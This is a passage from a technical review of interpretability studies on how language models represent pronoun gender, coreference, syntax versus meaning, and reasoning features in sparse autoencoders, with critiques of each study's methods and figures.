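| Layer 10, head 9 | she, her, herself | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 |
| Layer 11, head 7 | she, her, herself | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 |

The channel in layer 11 is by far the strongest of the three, but it is almost equally active whether the sentence is about David or Mary, so it can't determine which pronoun the model chooses. A researcher who looked only at the tokens it promotes would have mistaken it for the main gender feature.

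To reverse the model's choice, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activation of each gender channel with its average $a'_i$ on prompts of the opposite gender. They multiplied the resulting change by a factor $s$ and added it to the final residual stream:

$$\Delta R = s \sum_i \sigma_i\,(a'_i - \nu \cdot u_i)\,v_i$$

The table gives the logit of the right pronoun minus that of the opposite one, and the share of right answers that flipped.

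| Factor $s$ | "He" prompts | Flipped | "She" prompts | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.53 | – | 2.84 | – |
| 1 | −1.10 | 83.5% | 1.01 | 4.7% |
| 2 | −3.82 | 100% | −1.73 | 67.0% |
| 5 | −11.80 | 100% | −9.87 | 100% |
| 20 | −42.31 | 100% | −40.82 | 100% |

A difference of 2.53 makes the right pronoun about 13 times as likely as the other. A difference of −42 makes the wrong one more than a billion billion times as likely, which is far outside anything the model does on ordinary text. This reversal is nearly guaranteed because the researchers chose channels that point towards "he" or "she" and added the change after the last layer, where only a rescaling step and the dot products with the vocabulary remain. At that point, a large enough change towards "she" has to make "she" more likely than "he". The amplified swaps confirm where the channels point, which the weights already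 show, but they don't show how much the model relies on those channels.

The swap without amplification is more informative because it gives each channel a value typical of real prompts. The logit of "he" minus that of "she" averages 2.53 on masculine prompts and −2.84 on feminine ones, a gap of 5.37. The swap closes 68 per cent of that gap on masculine prompts and 34 per cent on feminine ones. By the sufficiency measure that Yao and colleagues used for agreement, the channels matter much more for turning "he" into "she" than for the reverse. These figures measure only the channels' direct effect on the output, since no later layer could respond to the change.

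### A technician called "they"

Tag questions mention one person, so repeating the nearest pronoun and tracking the right person seldom conflict. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used texts with two people. One text refers to a technician as "they" and then to a customer as "she". It ends with "The technician said that ___ had completed the repair." Three mechanisms would give three different answers:

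- Group binding retrieves the technician together with the pronoun the text used, and gives "they", the right answer.
- Recency repeats the last pronoun, "she".
- Stereotype ignores the text and gives the pronoun that the model associates with technicians, usually "he".

People make almost no errors on this task. Adding a sentence about a second person lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 83.2 to 51.2 per cent and Gemma-2-9B's from 93.6 to 80.4 per cent. Accuracy also varied by pronoun. OLMo-2-7B used "they" correctly in 30.7 per cent of texts with one person and 4.9 per cent of texts with two, but it used "he" correctly in over 98 per cent of both.

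The researchers determined the stereotype separately for each model by asking for a pronoun without any context, so "stereotype" means different things in different models. OLMo-2-1B chose "he" for all 60 occupations, including nurse, and OLMo-2-7B chose "she" for nearly all of them. In these two models, the "stereotype" is closer to a default pronoun that hardly depends on the occupation.

### Learning how much to swap

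Trinley and colleagues looked for each mechanism with a variant of distributed alignment search (DAS). In basic DAS, the researcher decides in advance how many dimensions to swap. Boundless DAS, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the number as well. It rotates the residual stream into new coordinates and swaps those that lie between two learned boundaries, $c_1$ and $c_2$. The share of coordinate $i$ that it swaps is

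$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - c_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{c_2 - i}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers $\beta$ from 50 to 0.1, which sharpens the boundaries. Suppose they are at 0 and 10. When $\beta$ is 50, the method swaps 28 per cent of coordinate 5 and 27 per cent of coordinate 15, so small adjustments can still move the boundary past either. When $\beta$ is 0.1, it swaps all of coordinate 5 and none of coordinate 15.

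The researchers made the swaps at the position where the model gives its answer. The prompt listed "he", "she" and "they" as options in random order, and the researchers compared the probabilities of only these three words. This setup keeps the scoring simple, but the list places all three pronouns between the story and the answer, so "most recent" means most recent in the story.

They built three datasets of 14,400 pairs each. In each dataset, two mechanisms should predict the same pronoun for the source text, and the third should predict a different one. In the dataset that isolates the stereotype, for example, the source text refers to the technician as "she" and mentions nobody else. Binding and recency then both predict "she", while the stereotype predicts "he".

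In the printed examples for the other two datasets, the source texts also mention only the technician, so the most recent pronoun is the technician's, and recency and binding should give the same answer. But the examples list a different pronoun for recency, the one the base text uses for the customer. If the full datasets follow this pattern, a swap that has no effect could count as a success for recency, because the model may already have been repeating the customer's pronoun before the swap.

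### Interchange accuracy in six models

The table gives the best interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) from a search over every second layer, with the layer in brackets. Guessing among three pronouns would give about 0.33.

| Model | Binding | Stereotype | Recency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.78 (8) | 0.74 (8) | 0.78 (8) |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.78 (12) | 0.60 (2) | 0.78 (6) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.94 (14) | 0.67 (14) | 0.64 (16) |
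| OLMo-2-13B | 0.62 (10) | 0.76 (10) | 0.72 (5) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.00 (10) | 0.90 (15) | 1.00 (10) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.74 (14) | 0.84 (7) | 0.76 (14) |

DAS found a subspace for every mechanism in every model, and no mechanism scored highest in every model. But the search mixed the datasets, so two mechanisms could both score well on pairs where they predict the same pronoun. The layers for OLMo-2-7B are also uncertain, because the same researchers list layers 8, 6 and 0 instead in a later test.

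Training on each dataset separately didn't settle which mechanism a model uses, because Qwen2.5-7B scored between 0.82 and 1.00 for all three mechanisms on all three datasets. The scores are probably all high because DAS can find a subspace that produces whichever pronoun the training rewards, which is close to Makelov and colleagues' objection to the method. Running DAS on an untrained copy of the model, as van Adrichem and colleagues did for tense, would show how much of the score comes from the search itself, but Trinley and colleagues report no such control.

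### Which subspaces overlap

A stricter test is to keep each learned subspace fixed and evaluate it on all three datasets. The table gives the IIA for three of the models.

| Model | Learned subspace | Dataset isolating recency | Dataset isolating binding | Dataset isolating stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Recency | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| | Binding | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| | Stereotype | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
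| Qwen2.5-7B | Recency | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| | Binding | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| | Stereotype | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Recency | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| | Binding | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| | Stereotype | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Binding and stereotype tend to score well or badly on the same datasets, while recency follows a different pattern, most clearly in Gemma. Trinley and colleagues conclude that binding and stereotype have overlapping subspaces and that recency is distinct. This is plausible, because binding and stereotype both tie a pronoun to the occupation, whereas recency depends only on position. But similar scores are indirect evidence of overlap, and measuring the angles between the subspaces would be more direct.

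The evidence that binding has its own subspace is weak. On the dataset meant to isolate binding, the binding subspace did not score highest in any of the six models. The stereotype subspace scored higher in Gemma and Llama, and the recency subspace scored higher in the other four.

### What "91 to 99.5 per cent" measures

Trinley and colleagues report that the three mechanisms together account for 91 to 99.5 per cent of the behaviour of ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The figure comes from a formula similar to the one that Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted to lists of entities. If binding predicts pronoun $g$, recency $r$ and stereotype $s$, the score of pronoun $a$ is

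$$\mathrm{logit}(a) = w_G\,\mathbf{1}\{a = g\} + w_R[r]\,\mathbf{1}\{a = r\} + w_S[s]\,\mathbf{1}\{a = s\}$$

To get data for the fit, they patched the whole residual stream in one layer from the source run into the base run and recorded the probabilities of the three pronouns. Because they patched the whole stream, the result provides no evidence about the subspaces that DAS had found.

Like Gur-Arieh and colleagues' scores, the percentages measure how similar the predicted and actual probabilities are, not how many predictions are correct. The measure is Jensen–Shannon similarity, on which even poor predictions can score high. If a model gives the three pronouns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a formula that always gives each pronoun one third would still score 0.92.

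Scores also stay high when the formula leaves mechanisms out:

| Model | All three | Without binding | Binding only | Stereotype only | Recency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.970 | 0.974 | 0.949 | 0.932 | 0.966 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.908 | 0.991 | 0.960 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.874 | 0.946 | 0.933 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.700 | 0.870 | 0.856 |

The researchers infer that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype and that binding contributes little. However, the comparison is uneven. Recency and stereotype each have a separate weight for every pronoun, while binding has a single weight, so only the first two can account for a model's general tendency to choose "he" or "they".

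Accuracy on the original task also suggests that binding matters more than this. When the second person has a different pronoun, recency always gives the wrong answer, and the stereotype is right only about a third of the time if the three pronouns are equally common. But Gemma-2-9B answered 80.4 per cent of these texts correctly, so it must have used the pronoun that the text gave the technician.

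### Two copying routes

To find the heads involved, Trinley and colleagues swapped the order of the sentences about the technician and the customer. They patched each head's output at the last token from one version into the other, then ranked the heads by how much they promoted the technician's pronoun or the customer's. The idea comes from earlier work on copying, which distinguished heads that copy whole concepts from heads that repeat individual tokens. In this task, a concept-level head would retrieve the technician and the pronoun as a unit, while a token-level head would repeat the last pronoun. The researchers then set the highest-ranked heads to zero on 50 new texts.

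Removing concept-level heads often made the model much less accurate. Removing 11 heads lowered accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16 in OLMo-2-1B, and removing 29 lowered it from 0.88 to 0.30 in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the same number of random heads lowered it by only 0.07 in both models. Llama-3.1-8B was the exception. Its accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.96, no more than with random heads, so its concept-level copying may be spread over more heads than the ranking identified.

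Token-level copying seemed more spread out in most models. In OLMo-2-1B, it took the removal of 72 heads to lower accuracy from 0.80 to 0.44, and removing random heads already lowered it by 0.22. In two models, removing token-level heads raised accuracy, from 0.48 to 0.76 in Llama-3.1-8B after the removal of 21 heads and from 0.46 to 0.90 in Qwen2.5-7B after the removal of just one. These gains are the study's best evidence that the mechanisms compete, since removing heads should rarely improve accuracy unless those heads were pushing the model towards the wrong answer. The Qwen result also shows that token-level copying isn't spread out in every model.

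Trinley and colleagues assign both binding and stereotype to the concept-level route, which would explain why the two subspaces overlap. The head experiment can't confirm this because its printed example uses "he" for the technician, and most of the models also favor "he" for technicians by stereotype. A head that makes "he" more likely could therefore be retrieving either the binding or the stereotype. An example that used "she" for the technician would distinguish between them.

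The texts all come from English templates, and the tests covered at most one intervening sentence and three pronouns. The results may differ for languages that mark gender on more words.

### "Them" for Mary and her sister

A plural pronoun adds another step, because the model has to identify which people form a group. Dang and colleagues studied this mainly in Qwen3-1.7B. After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", the model tends to continue with "them", although "her" is also possible. After "Mary and her bike", "her" should be more likely than "them", because people don't usually wave at bikes.

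They first measured how the wording affects the choice, using about 350 prompts and a regression on the probability of the plural pronoun minus that of the singular one. For pairs that differ in gender, the regression predicts:

| Second item | Joined by "and" | Joined by "with" |
|---|---|---|
| Name (David) | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| Relative (her brother) | 0.13 | −0.46 |
| Object (her bike) | −0.53 | −0.63 |

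A plural pronoun is most likely when the two items are of the same kind and "and" joins them. Psycholinguists have found both effects in humans. When "and" joined two people, whether they had the same gender made no significant difference.

For the patching experiments, Dang and colleagues wrote 300 sentences with a relative and 300 with an object. The two versions had the same number of tokens, and the researchers kept only the sentences with a relative for which the model chose the plural. They then patched in activations from the "bike" version, or from a version with "with" instead of "and", and measured the change in the probability of the plural pronoun. They describe three kinds of heads:

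- Pronoun-selection heads (L23H12 and L23H13) attend from the last word to both Mary and the sister, or only to Mary in the "bike" version. Layer 23 is the only layer whose attention affects the output directly.
- A plurality-formation head (L17H9) attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister". In the "bike" version its attention stops at "her", and with "with" it almost ignores the sister.
- A pronoun-interpretation head (L13H6) attends from each pronoun to its antecedent, from "he" to John and from "her" to Mary. When the researchers added "them" to the prompt, it attended from there to the whole phrase.

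Patching the query at the last word in the selection heads had no effect, but patching their key and value vectors at "sister" strongly reduced the probability of "them". The information that favours a plural is therefore already at "sister" when the model chooses the pronoun. The more a selection head attended to the second item rather than to Mary, the more the model preferred the plural, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.78.

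Replacing "sister" with "bike" changes whether there is a group, but it also replaces a person with a thing. Heads that respond to whether a noun refers to a person would pass the same test. The phrase using "with" is a better control, because "Mary with her sister" still mentions two people.

The role of L17H9 is also less clear than its name suggests. Of the heads tested, it had the strongest effect on the value vector at "sister", which can contain only what earlier components wrote at that position. But the head was named for its attention from the last word, and what it collects there goes into the last word's stream, so this can't explain the effect at "sister". Dang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT2-medium, but they did not analyse the MLPs and left open whether the circuit is specific to coreference.

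### Referent, word or stereotype

A direction that separates "he" from "she" contexts could represent the gender of the person the text is about, the meaning of a word such as "sister", or a stereotype associated with a word such as "nurse". Training a probe can't distinguish these possibilities if all three always predict the same pronoun in the training sentences.

To test whether a gender direction encodes a property of the word or the gender of the person it refers to, researchers can change the person while keeping the word the same. In *Is She Even Relevant?*, Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026) trained a BERT model on Dutch text and found a direction that separates masculine from feminine words. They then gave the model sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber") and checked which side of the boundary the vector for "loodgieter" fell on. If the direction encoded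 the person's gender, the vector should fall on the feminine side. The vectors matched the person's gender far more often when the profession fitted the stereotype, and professions with a generic form stayed on the masculine side even after "zij".

So at the profession word, the direction mostly reflects the word itself, and Klein and colleagues did not test whether it affects the model's predictions. The model might still store the woman's gender at "zij" or along another direction.

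In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) compared prompts like "The sister is nice, isn't" with prompts like "The nurse is nice, isn't" to separate a word's meaning from gender stereotype. In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B, they searched for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's behaviour on one type of prompt, then tested it on the others. One circuit, found on prompts that ask for the gender of people described by a stereotyped term, fully preserved Llama's behaviour on prompts such as "She identifies as".

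Ablating the neurons that mattered most for stereotyped predictions also made the models much worse at factual ones. On some bias benchmarks, this damage looked like an improvement. Marks and colleagues had removed gender features from their profession classifier without this damage because the classifier didn't need gender to do its job, whereas a language model needs it to write about sisters.

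A shared circuit doesn't prove a shared direction, since one head can carry several kinds of information in different dimensions. Dunefsky and Cohan compared directions in GPT-Neo-1.3B by calculating them from the weights. Let $n$ be the vector that picks out the logit of "she" minus that of "he", $W_U$ the matrix of output vectors and $W_{OV}$ a head's combined value and output matrix. The direction that the head reads to favour "she" is

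$$y = (W_U W_{OV})^{\top} n$$

and for a chain of heads one multiplies by each head's matrix in turn. They calculated a second direction for stereotyped occupations, with "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" on one side and "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor" on the other. Along two routes that begin at a person's name, the directions for pronouns and occupations had cosine similarities of 0.966 and 0.977, far above the level of chance (about 0.02).

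Part of this similarity may arise because both calculations pass through the same two early heads, whose matrices favour some directions over others. But the occupation direction also predicted the model's actual preference among occupations well, with an $r^2$ of 0.88 on 600 prompts, and it was most active on names like "Rita" and "Catherine". GPT-Neo therefore seems to extract one gender feature from a name and use it to predict both "she" and "nurse". This evidence suggests that the feature represents the gender associated with a name, and that the stereotype comes from how later components use it.

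*ProText* (Kotek, Bowler and colleagues, 2026) tested longer texts and found that models misgendered the main character in under 5 per cent of cases when the text used "he" or "she". When the text used "they" or no pronoun, models often added a gendered pronoun, which always matched the gender stereotype. In German, articles and nouns also mark grammatical gender, but *GRUFF* (2026) reports that occupational bias can override even these cues.

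To show that a direction describes one particular person, researchers would have to replace its value for the technician with one from another text and check that the technician's pronoun changes while the customer's stays the same. Feng and Steinhardt used this kind of check for people and countries, but none of these studies of gender did.

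## Tests that separate grammatical form from meaning

A feature that seems to track what a text says may instead track how it is worded. Wording and meaning usually change together, so researchers separate them with matched sets of sentences. In one set, the grammatical form stays the same while the meaning changes, as in "The keys are missing" and "The dogs are hungry". In the other, the meaning stays the same while the form changes, as in "The keys are missing" and "Nobody can find the keys". A feature for form should respond similarly to the first pair and differently to the second, and a feature for meaning should do the reverse.

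Neither set is enough by itself. The word "keys" occurs in both paraphrases, so a feature that responds only to that word could be mistaken for one that responds to meaning. Translations help because they keep the meaning and replace nearly all the words.

### Twins, paraphrases and translations

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) used all three kinds of match to study DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters. They defined form as a sequence of parts of speech. "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars" are "syntax twins" because both consist of a pronoun, a modal verb, an adverb, a verb, an article and a plural noun. A paraphrase of the first is "The rules must be followed with care". Chatbots wrote about 2,100 sentences of six to ten words, following 96 part-of-speech templates, and then produced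 the twins, paraphrases and translations.

Part-of-speech sequences are only a rough substitute for syntax. "She opened the cabinet with a key" and "She admired the lock on the cabinet" have the same sequence, but "with a key" modifies the verb "opened" and "on the cabinet" modifies the noun "lock". Acevedo and colleagues checked samples from every template by hand and found that most templates had a single structure in practice.

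To isolate form, they averaged the residual-stream vectors of the twins that share a template. The twins' meanings differ and largely average out, leaving what they call the syntax centroid, $S$. For the meaning centroid, $T$, they averaged the vectors of one sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. Neither average includes the sentence under study. The twins' meanings don't cancel completely, because some templates have only about five sentences, and the average of five unrelated vectors still has about a fifth of their squared length.

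They then subtracted the part of the sentence's vector $X$ that lies along a centroid $S$, $(X \cdot S / \lVert S \rVert^2)\,S$, as amnesic probing does with a probe's direction. If $X$ is (4, 2) and $S$ is (1, 1), this leaves (1, −1), which is at right angles to $S$. Amnesic probing removes the same directions from every sentence, but here each template and each sentence's meaning has its own direction. Subtracting the whole centroid would be a mistake, because two vectors with almost no component along it would both gain the same new component and look alike.

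### Comparing neighbourhoods

The researchers turned each sentence into one vector, either by joining the vectors of its last few tokens end to end or by averaging them. To compare the original sentences with their twins, they took each original's nearest neighbour among the originals and checked how close the corresponding two twins were. If the neighbour's twin is the closest of all the twins, its rank is 1. With $N$ sentences and an average rank of $\bar r$, taken in both directions,

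$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{2\bar r}{N}$$

With 2,000 sentences, an average rank of 200 gives a similarity of 0.8. Unrelated sentences have an average rank of about 1,000, which gives a similarity of about 0.

For twins, the similarity of the joined vectors was above 0.7 in every layer of DeepSeek-V3. It was lower for averaged vectors, which lose word order, but stayed above 0.4. For paraphrases, similarity was low in the early layers, high in the middle ones, and did not clearly fall until the last layer. The high early values for twins are partly expected, because twins have the same kinds of words in the same places before any attention head has combined them. The rise for paraphrases is better evidence of what the model computes, since paraphrases start out looking different.

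Removing a sentence's own syntax centroid made syntactic twins much less similar, and removing its meaning centroid did the same to paraphrases, mostly in the middle layers. Centroids from other sentences generally had less effect. But with joined vectors, removing the wrong syntax centroid in the middle layers also reduced similarity a lot, so the evidence that the effect is specific to one template is weaker there.

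Acevedo and colleagues then tested each removal on the other kind of sentence pair. Removing the meaning centroid hardly changed the similarity of twins and had no more effect than removing a random centroid. Removing the syntax centroid made paraphrases clearly less similar, but less so than removing the meaning centroid. By this measure, form is separable from meaning, but the reverse is only partly true.

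### Why the probes show no such asymmetry

A second test used two probes. The syntax probe is a linear classifier that picks one of the 96 templates. The meaning probe compares a sentence's vector with those of all the paraphrases, and its score is how often the right one is among the three closest. The table gives the best score from any layer in a single run.

| Removed from the sentence's vector | Right template | Right paraphrase in top three |
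|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Its meaning centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Its syntax centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| A random meaning centroid | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| A random syntax centroid | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Here, each removal harms only the property it targets, and removing syntax makes paraphrases slightly easier to find. Two smaller models, Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, show the same pattern.

Acevedo and colleagues suggest that meaning depends partly on structural facts, such as where a noun stands relative to the verb, so removing syntax also removes some meaning. That would explain the neighbourhood result, but the paraphrase probe should then have got worse too, and it did not. More likely, the two tests measure different things. The probe compares a sentence directly with its own paraphrase, which has a different structure, so removing syntax removes an irrelevant difference between them.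 The neighbourhood measure compares relations among the originals with relations among the paraphrases. If a chatbot tends to turn active sentences of one template into similar passives, sentences that are neighbours because of their structure will have paraphrases that are neighbours for the same reason. Some of the "semantic" similarity would then be structural, and removing the syntax centroid would lower it without any loss of meaning. There could also be losses in the middle layers that the table omits, because it shows only the best layer. Nobody has tested either explanation.

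The drop from 0.85 to 0.10 is also less impressive than it looks. The researchers trained the classifier on unaltered twins, the same sentences that make up the syntax centroids, and did not retrain it after the removal. The removal relies on knowing each sentence's correct template, because it makes the sentence's representation perpendicular to that template's average. A classifier that picks the most similar template will then nearly always pick a different one, even if plenty of information about form remains. Amnesic probing avoids this problem by training a new probe after every deletion.

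In contrast, the meaning probe still scored 0.66 after meaning was removed, compared with about 0.002 for guessing, so much of the information that identifies a paraphrase survived. Some of that information may be English words that the paraphrases share, which an average over translations doesn't contain.

Once the average over all sentences is subtracted, the two centroids together account for at most about 40 per cent of the vectors' squared length in the middle layers. The syntax part is larger in early layers and the meaning part in the middle. The rest may include the identity of individual words and aspects of form and meaning that a simple average misses. Acevedo and colleagues did not intervene while a model was generating text, so their results show where the information is but not whether the model uses it.

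In saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9b, the syntax centroids accounted for up to about half of the squared length very early in training, with a surge at step 512. The share for meaning grew later. At step 512, the smaller Pythia models that Yao and colleagues studied still preferred singular verbs regardless of the subject, so vectors may group by part of speech before a model has learned agreement.

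### Using time instead of matched sentences

Somebody has to write matched sentences, and they are usually short. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) tried to separate form from meaning in ordinary text by assuming that meaning persists across more tokens than grammatical form does. For example, a passage about plant biology stays on that topic for many tokens, while "plural noun" applies to one word and not the next. Ordinary SAEs process each token separately, so they can't use this difference.

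The temporal SAE has about 16,000 features and reserves the first 20 per cent for "high-level" properties. Its training loss has three parts. The high-level features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can on their own, all the features together must reconstruct it better, and the high-level features must be similar at neighbouring tokens. For a batch of $N$ passages, with $z_t^{(i)}$ the high-level features at token $t$ of passage $i$ and $s$ the cosine similarity, the third part is

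$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

plus the same expression with the two tokens exchanged. The denominator prevents an easy way out. Take a batch of two passages. If a token's features have a similarity of 0.9 with the previous token and 0.1 with the other passage, the loss is 0.37. If the features never changed at all, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would be 0.69. Training therefore favours features that are steady within a passage but differ between passages. The other 80 per cent of the features have no such constraint and pick up what is left.

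Bhalla and colleagues trained these SAEs on Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2b and tested them on exam questions. They used probes on the features to predict the subject of a question, which question a token came from, and the token's part of speech. Temporal SAEs did much better than ordinary ones on the first two and about equally well on the third. The high-level group specialised in subject and question, and the remaining features in part of speech. A comparison SAE with the same two groups but no temporal term showed no such division, which is good evidence that the temporal term causes it. Reconstruction was only slightly worse, with 94 per cent of the variance explained in Pythia compared with 95.

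They also steered Gemma with 30 features and had a language model judge the results. Steering with high-level features was better at producing coherent text with the intended content. With ordinary features, strong steering often made the model repeat a single token. This is probably because steering adds the same vector at every position, which suits a feature that normally stays active through a passage better than one that marks single words.

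The division depends on the settings, however. The table shows how much four changes raised or lowered probe accuracy in Pythia-160m.

| Change to the training | Subject | Question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random recent token, not the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Reserve 50 per cent of features as high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Reserve 10 per cent | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
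| Reward similarity without contrasting passages | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

The first two changes make it easier to recognize individual questions but harder to read parts of speech. Researchers looking for grammatical features should therefore keep the high-level group small and the comparison local.

### Slow grammar and fast meaning

Some properties of form change slowly. A contract stays formal throughout, a novel may stay in the past tense for hundreds of pages, and the line width that Claude estimates when breaking lines is the same across a document. The temporal term should push such properties into the high-level group along with the topic. This happens with register (level of formality). When Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated texts and listed the eight most active features, one was labeled "Formal language".

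The paper defines high-level properties as those that don't depend on the particular token. This includes register, so calling the group "semantic" goes further than the definition allows. The paper's grammar test used only parts of speech, which change at almost every word and so suit the assumption. Tense would be a harder test. Researchers could keep a story's events fixed, switch it from past to present tense halfway through, and check which group of features changes. The exam subjects are also an imperfect measure of meaning, since mathematics questions differ from history questions in symbols and layout as well as topic.

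Meaning can also change quickly. A single "not" reverses what a sentence says, and nothing about the topic changes.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) instead divided activations by predictability. Their method, also called a temporal SAE, uses an attention layer to estimate the part of an activation that is predictable from earlier tokens, and a sparse code to represent the part that is new. They had found that the activations of the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current token's activation.

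To check the result, they split each sequence of activations into a slowly changing part and a rapidly changing part of equal energy, then measured how similar each code was to each part. The predictable code scored 0.75 for the slow part and 0.18 for the fast part, and the new-information code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Ordinary SAEs scored between 0.35 and 0.37 for the slow part and 0.54 for the fast part. In a children's story, the predictable code grouped tokens by event, while an ordinary SAE grouped all occurrences of "and" together.

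The predictable part also contains grammar. In "The old man the boat", readers first take "old man" as a noun phrase and then must reinterpret "man" as a verb. Lubana and colleagues found that the predictable code related the words in line with the correct reading, while ordinary SAEs failed to do so. The examples are few, but they count against treating syntax as purely local, because the structure of this sentence becomes clear only from several words together.

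### Learning how long each feature lasts

Both methods decide in advance which part of the code will carry slow information. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training choose a timescale for each feature. Feature $j$ has an activation $a_j$ at the current token and a state $h_j$ that carries over from earlier ones:

$$h_j^{\text{new}} = \lambda_j\, h_j^{\text{old}} + (1-\lambda_j)\, a_j$$

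The decoder reconstructs the model's activation from the states. After a feature stops being active, its state halves in about 7 tokens if $\lambda_j$ is 0.9 and in about 69 if $\lambda_j$ is 0.99. A high $\lambda_j$ is useful in training only if the feature's past helps reconstruct later activations.

Most features were fast, and a few were slow. For comparison, Luo and colleagues trained Bhalla and colleagues' temporal SAE, which divides features into preset high-level and low-level groups. The two groups did not differ clearly in how long their signals lasted. In Pythia-160m, the high-level group fluctuated more from token to token than the low-level group (0.18 versus 0.11), whereas Bhalla and colleagues had reported the opposite (0.09 versus 0.17). In Gemma, the high-level group fluctuated less, as intended. The preset division may therefore be sensitive to details of training.

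The slowest features predicted the current topic of a text almost as well as features selected using topic labels. Yet slow features became active unusually often at punctuation marks and conjunctions, and fast features at nouns. This is the opposite of what one would expect if content words activated meaning features and function words activated grammar features. It fits the earlier evidence that models store information about a sentence at its full stop. A researcher who labels a slow feature by the tokens where it is most active might call it a comma feature and miss that it tracks the topic.

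*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, a LessWrong post, describes small matched tests that suggest a similar difference between single features and the full set of feature activations. It compares 241 sets of texts, most of which express the same content in different forms, such as a formula and a verbal description. In GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B, the features most specific to a category overlapped little between forms of the same content (0.15 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the full sets of activations were more similar within a topic than between topics. These tests are exploratory. Texts on the same topic share vocabulary, which could explain some of the similarity, and some similarity scores differ between the post's summary and its main text.

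### When "style" meant sentence structure

Researchers can also use matched sets to train maps that separate form from meaning, but the result depends on what the person who made the pairs held fixed. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, wanted to rewrite texts in a new style without changing their content. In a side experiment with 20,000 news headlines, they had Llama 3.1 8B write two variants of each headline, one with the same content and a different style, the other with the same style and different content. They then trained one map to extract content from a headline's embedding, another to extract style, and a third to rebuild the embedding from both.

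The rebuilding worked, but the separation mostly did not. The "style" representation largely captured a headline's grammatical skeleton, because the prompt for same-style variants had told Llama to preserve it. For example, when the method combined a headline about New York's electoral districts with the style of one that began "Togo: How AI Helped", the result began "NYC:" and left out the court ruling that the original reported. Wibisono and Wang give no score for this experiment, so their examples are the only evidence.

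They also prove that the two representations separate perfectly if three training losses reach zero and content and style vary independently. The theorem doesn't help here because the pairs determine what counts as content and style. If the pairs define style as sentence structure, even the best possible training will extract sentence structure.

Content can also leak into embeddings meant to capture only style. Wibisono and Wang tested two existing style embeddings on simple reviews such as "This broccoli is magnificent and flavorful", where the item is the content and the adjectives are the style. A classifier using these embeddings could tell whether a review was about food or drink with 97 and 96 per cent accuracy. With Wibisono and Wang's own style embedding, accuracy fell to 52 per cent, close to chance, but a classifier could still tell positive from negative reviews perfectly. Style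 and content can therefore be separated when sentences are this simple and both properties are exactly defined.

### Reasoning features that follow phrases

To find SAE features that represent reasoning, several research groups have compared worked solutions with ordinary text. But worked solutions also contain more phrases like "wait" and "let's break down". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features respond to the reasoning or to these phrases.

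In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, one study took the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from other text. It then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature into text without reasoning, for example three single words or one three-word phrase. Between 45 and 90 per cent of the features in each combination responded, some only weakly. In the 14 main combinations, between 23 and 66 per cent had a large response.

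For 248 of the features that had not responded, Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature might be detecting. It then searched for text without reasoning that strongly activated the feature, and for paraphrases of worked solutions that left it almost inactive. Based on these counterexamples, none of the 248 tracked reasoning itself. Many responded to openers such as "I need to figure out" or to formal academic phrasing.

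Ma and colleagues suggest why SAEs might favour wording. Suppose a reasoning passage adds two parts, each of length 1, to the activation. One is a fixed cue, such as the direction for "wait", and the other varies from passage to passage and is spread over 100 directions, with a strength of about 0.1 in each. A sparsity penalty that reduces every strength by 0.2, and sets anything smaller to zero, leaves the cue at 0.8 and deletes about 95 per cent of the 100 directions. The SAE therefore keeps the cue and loses most of the varying part, although the two were equally large.

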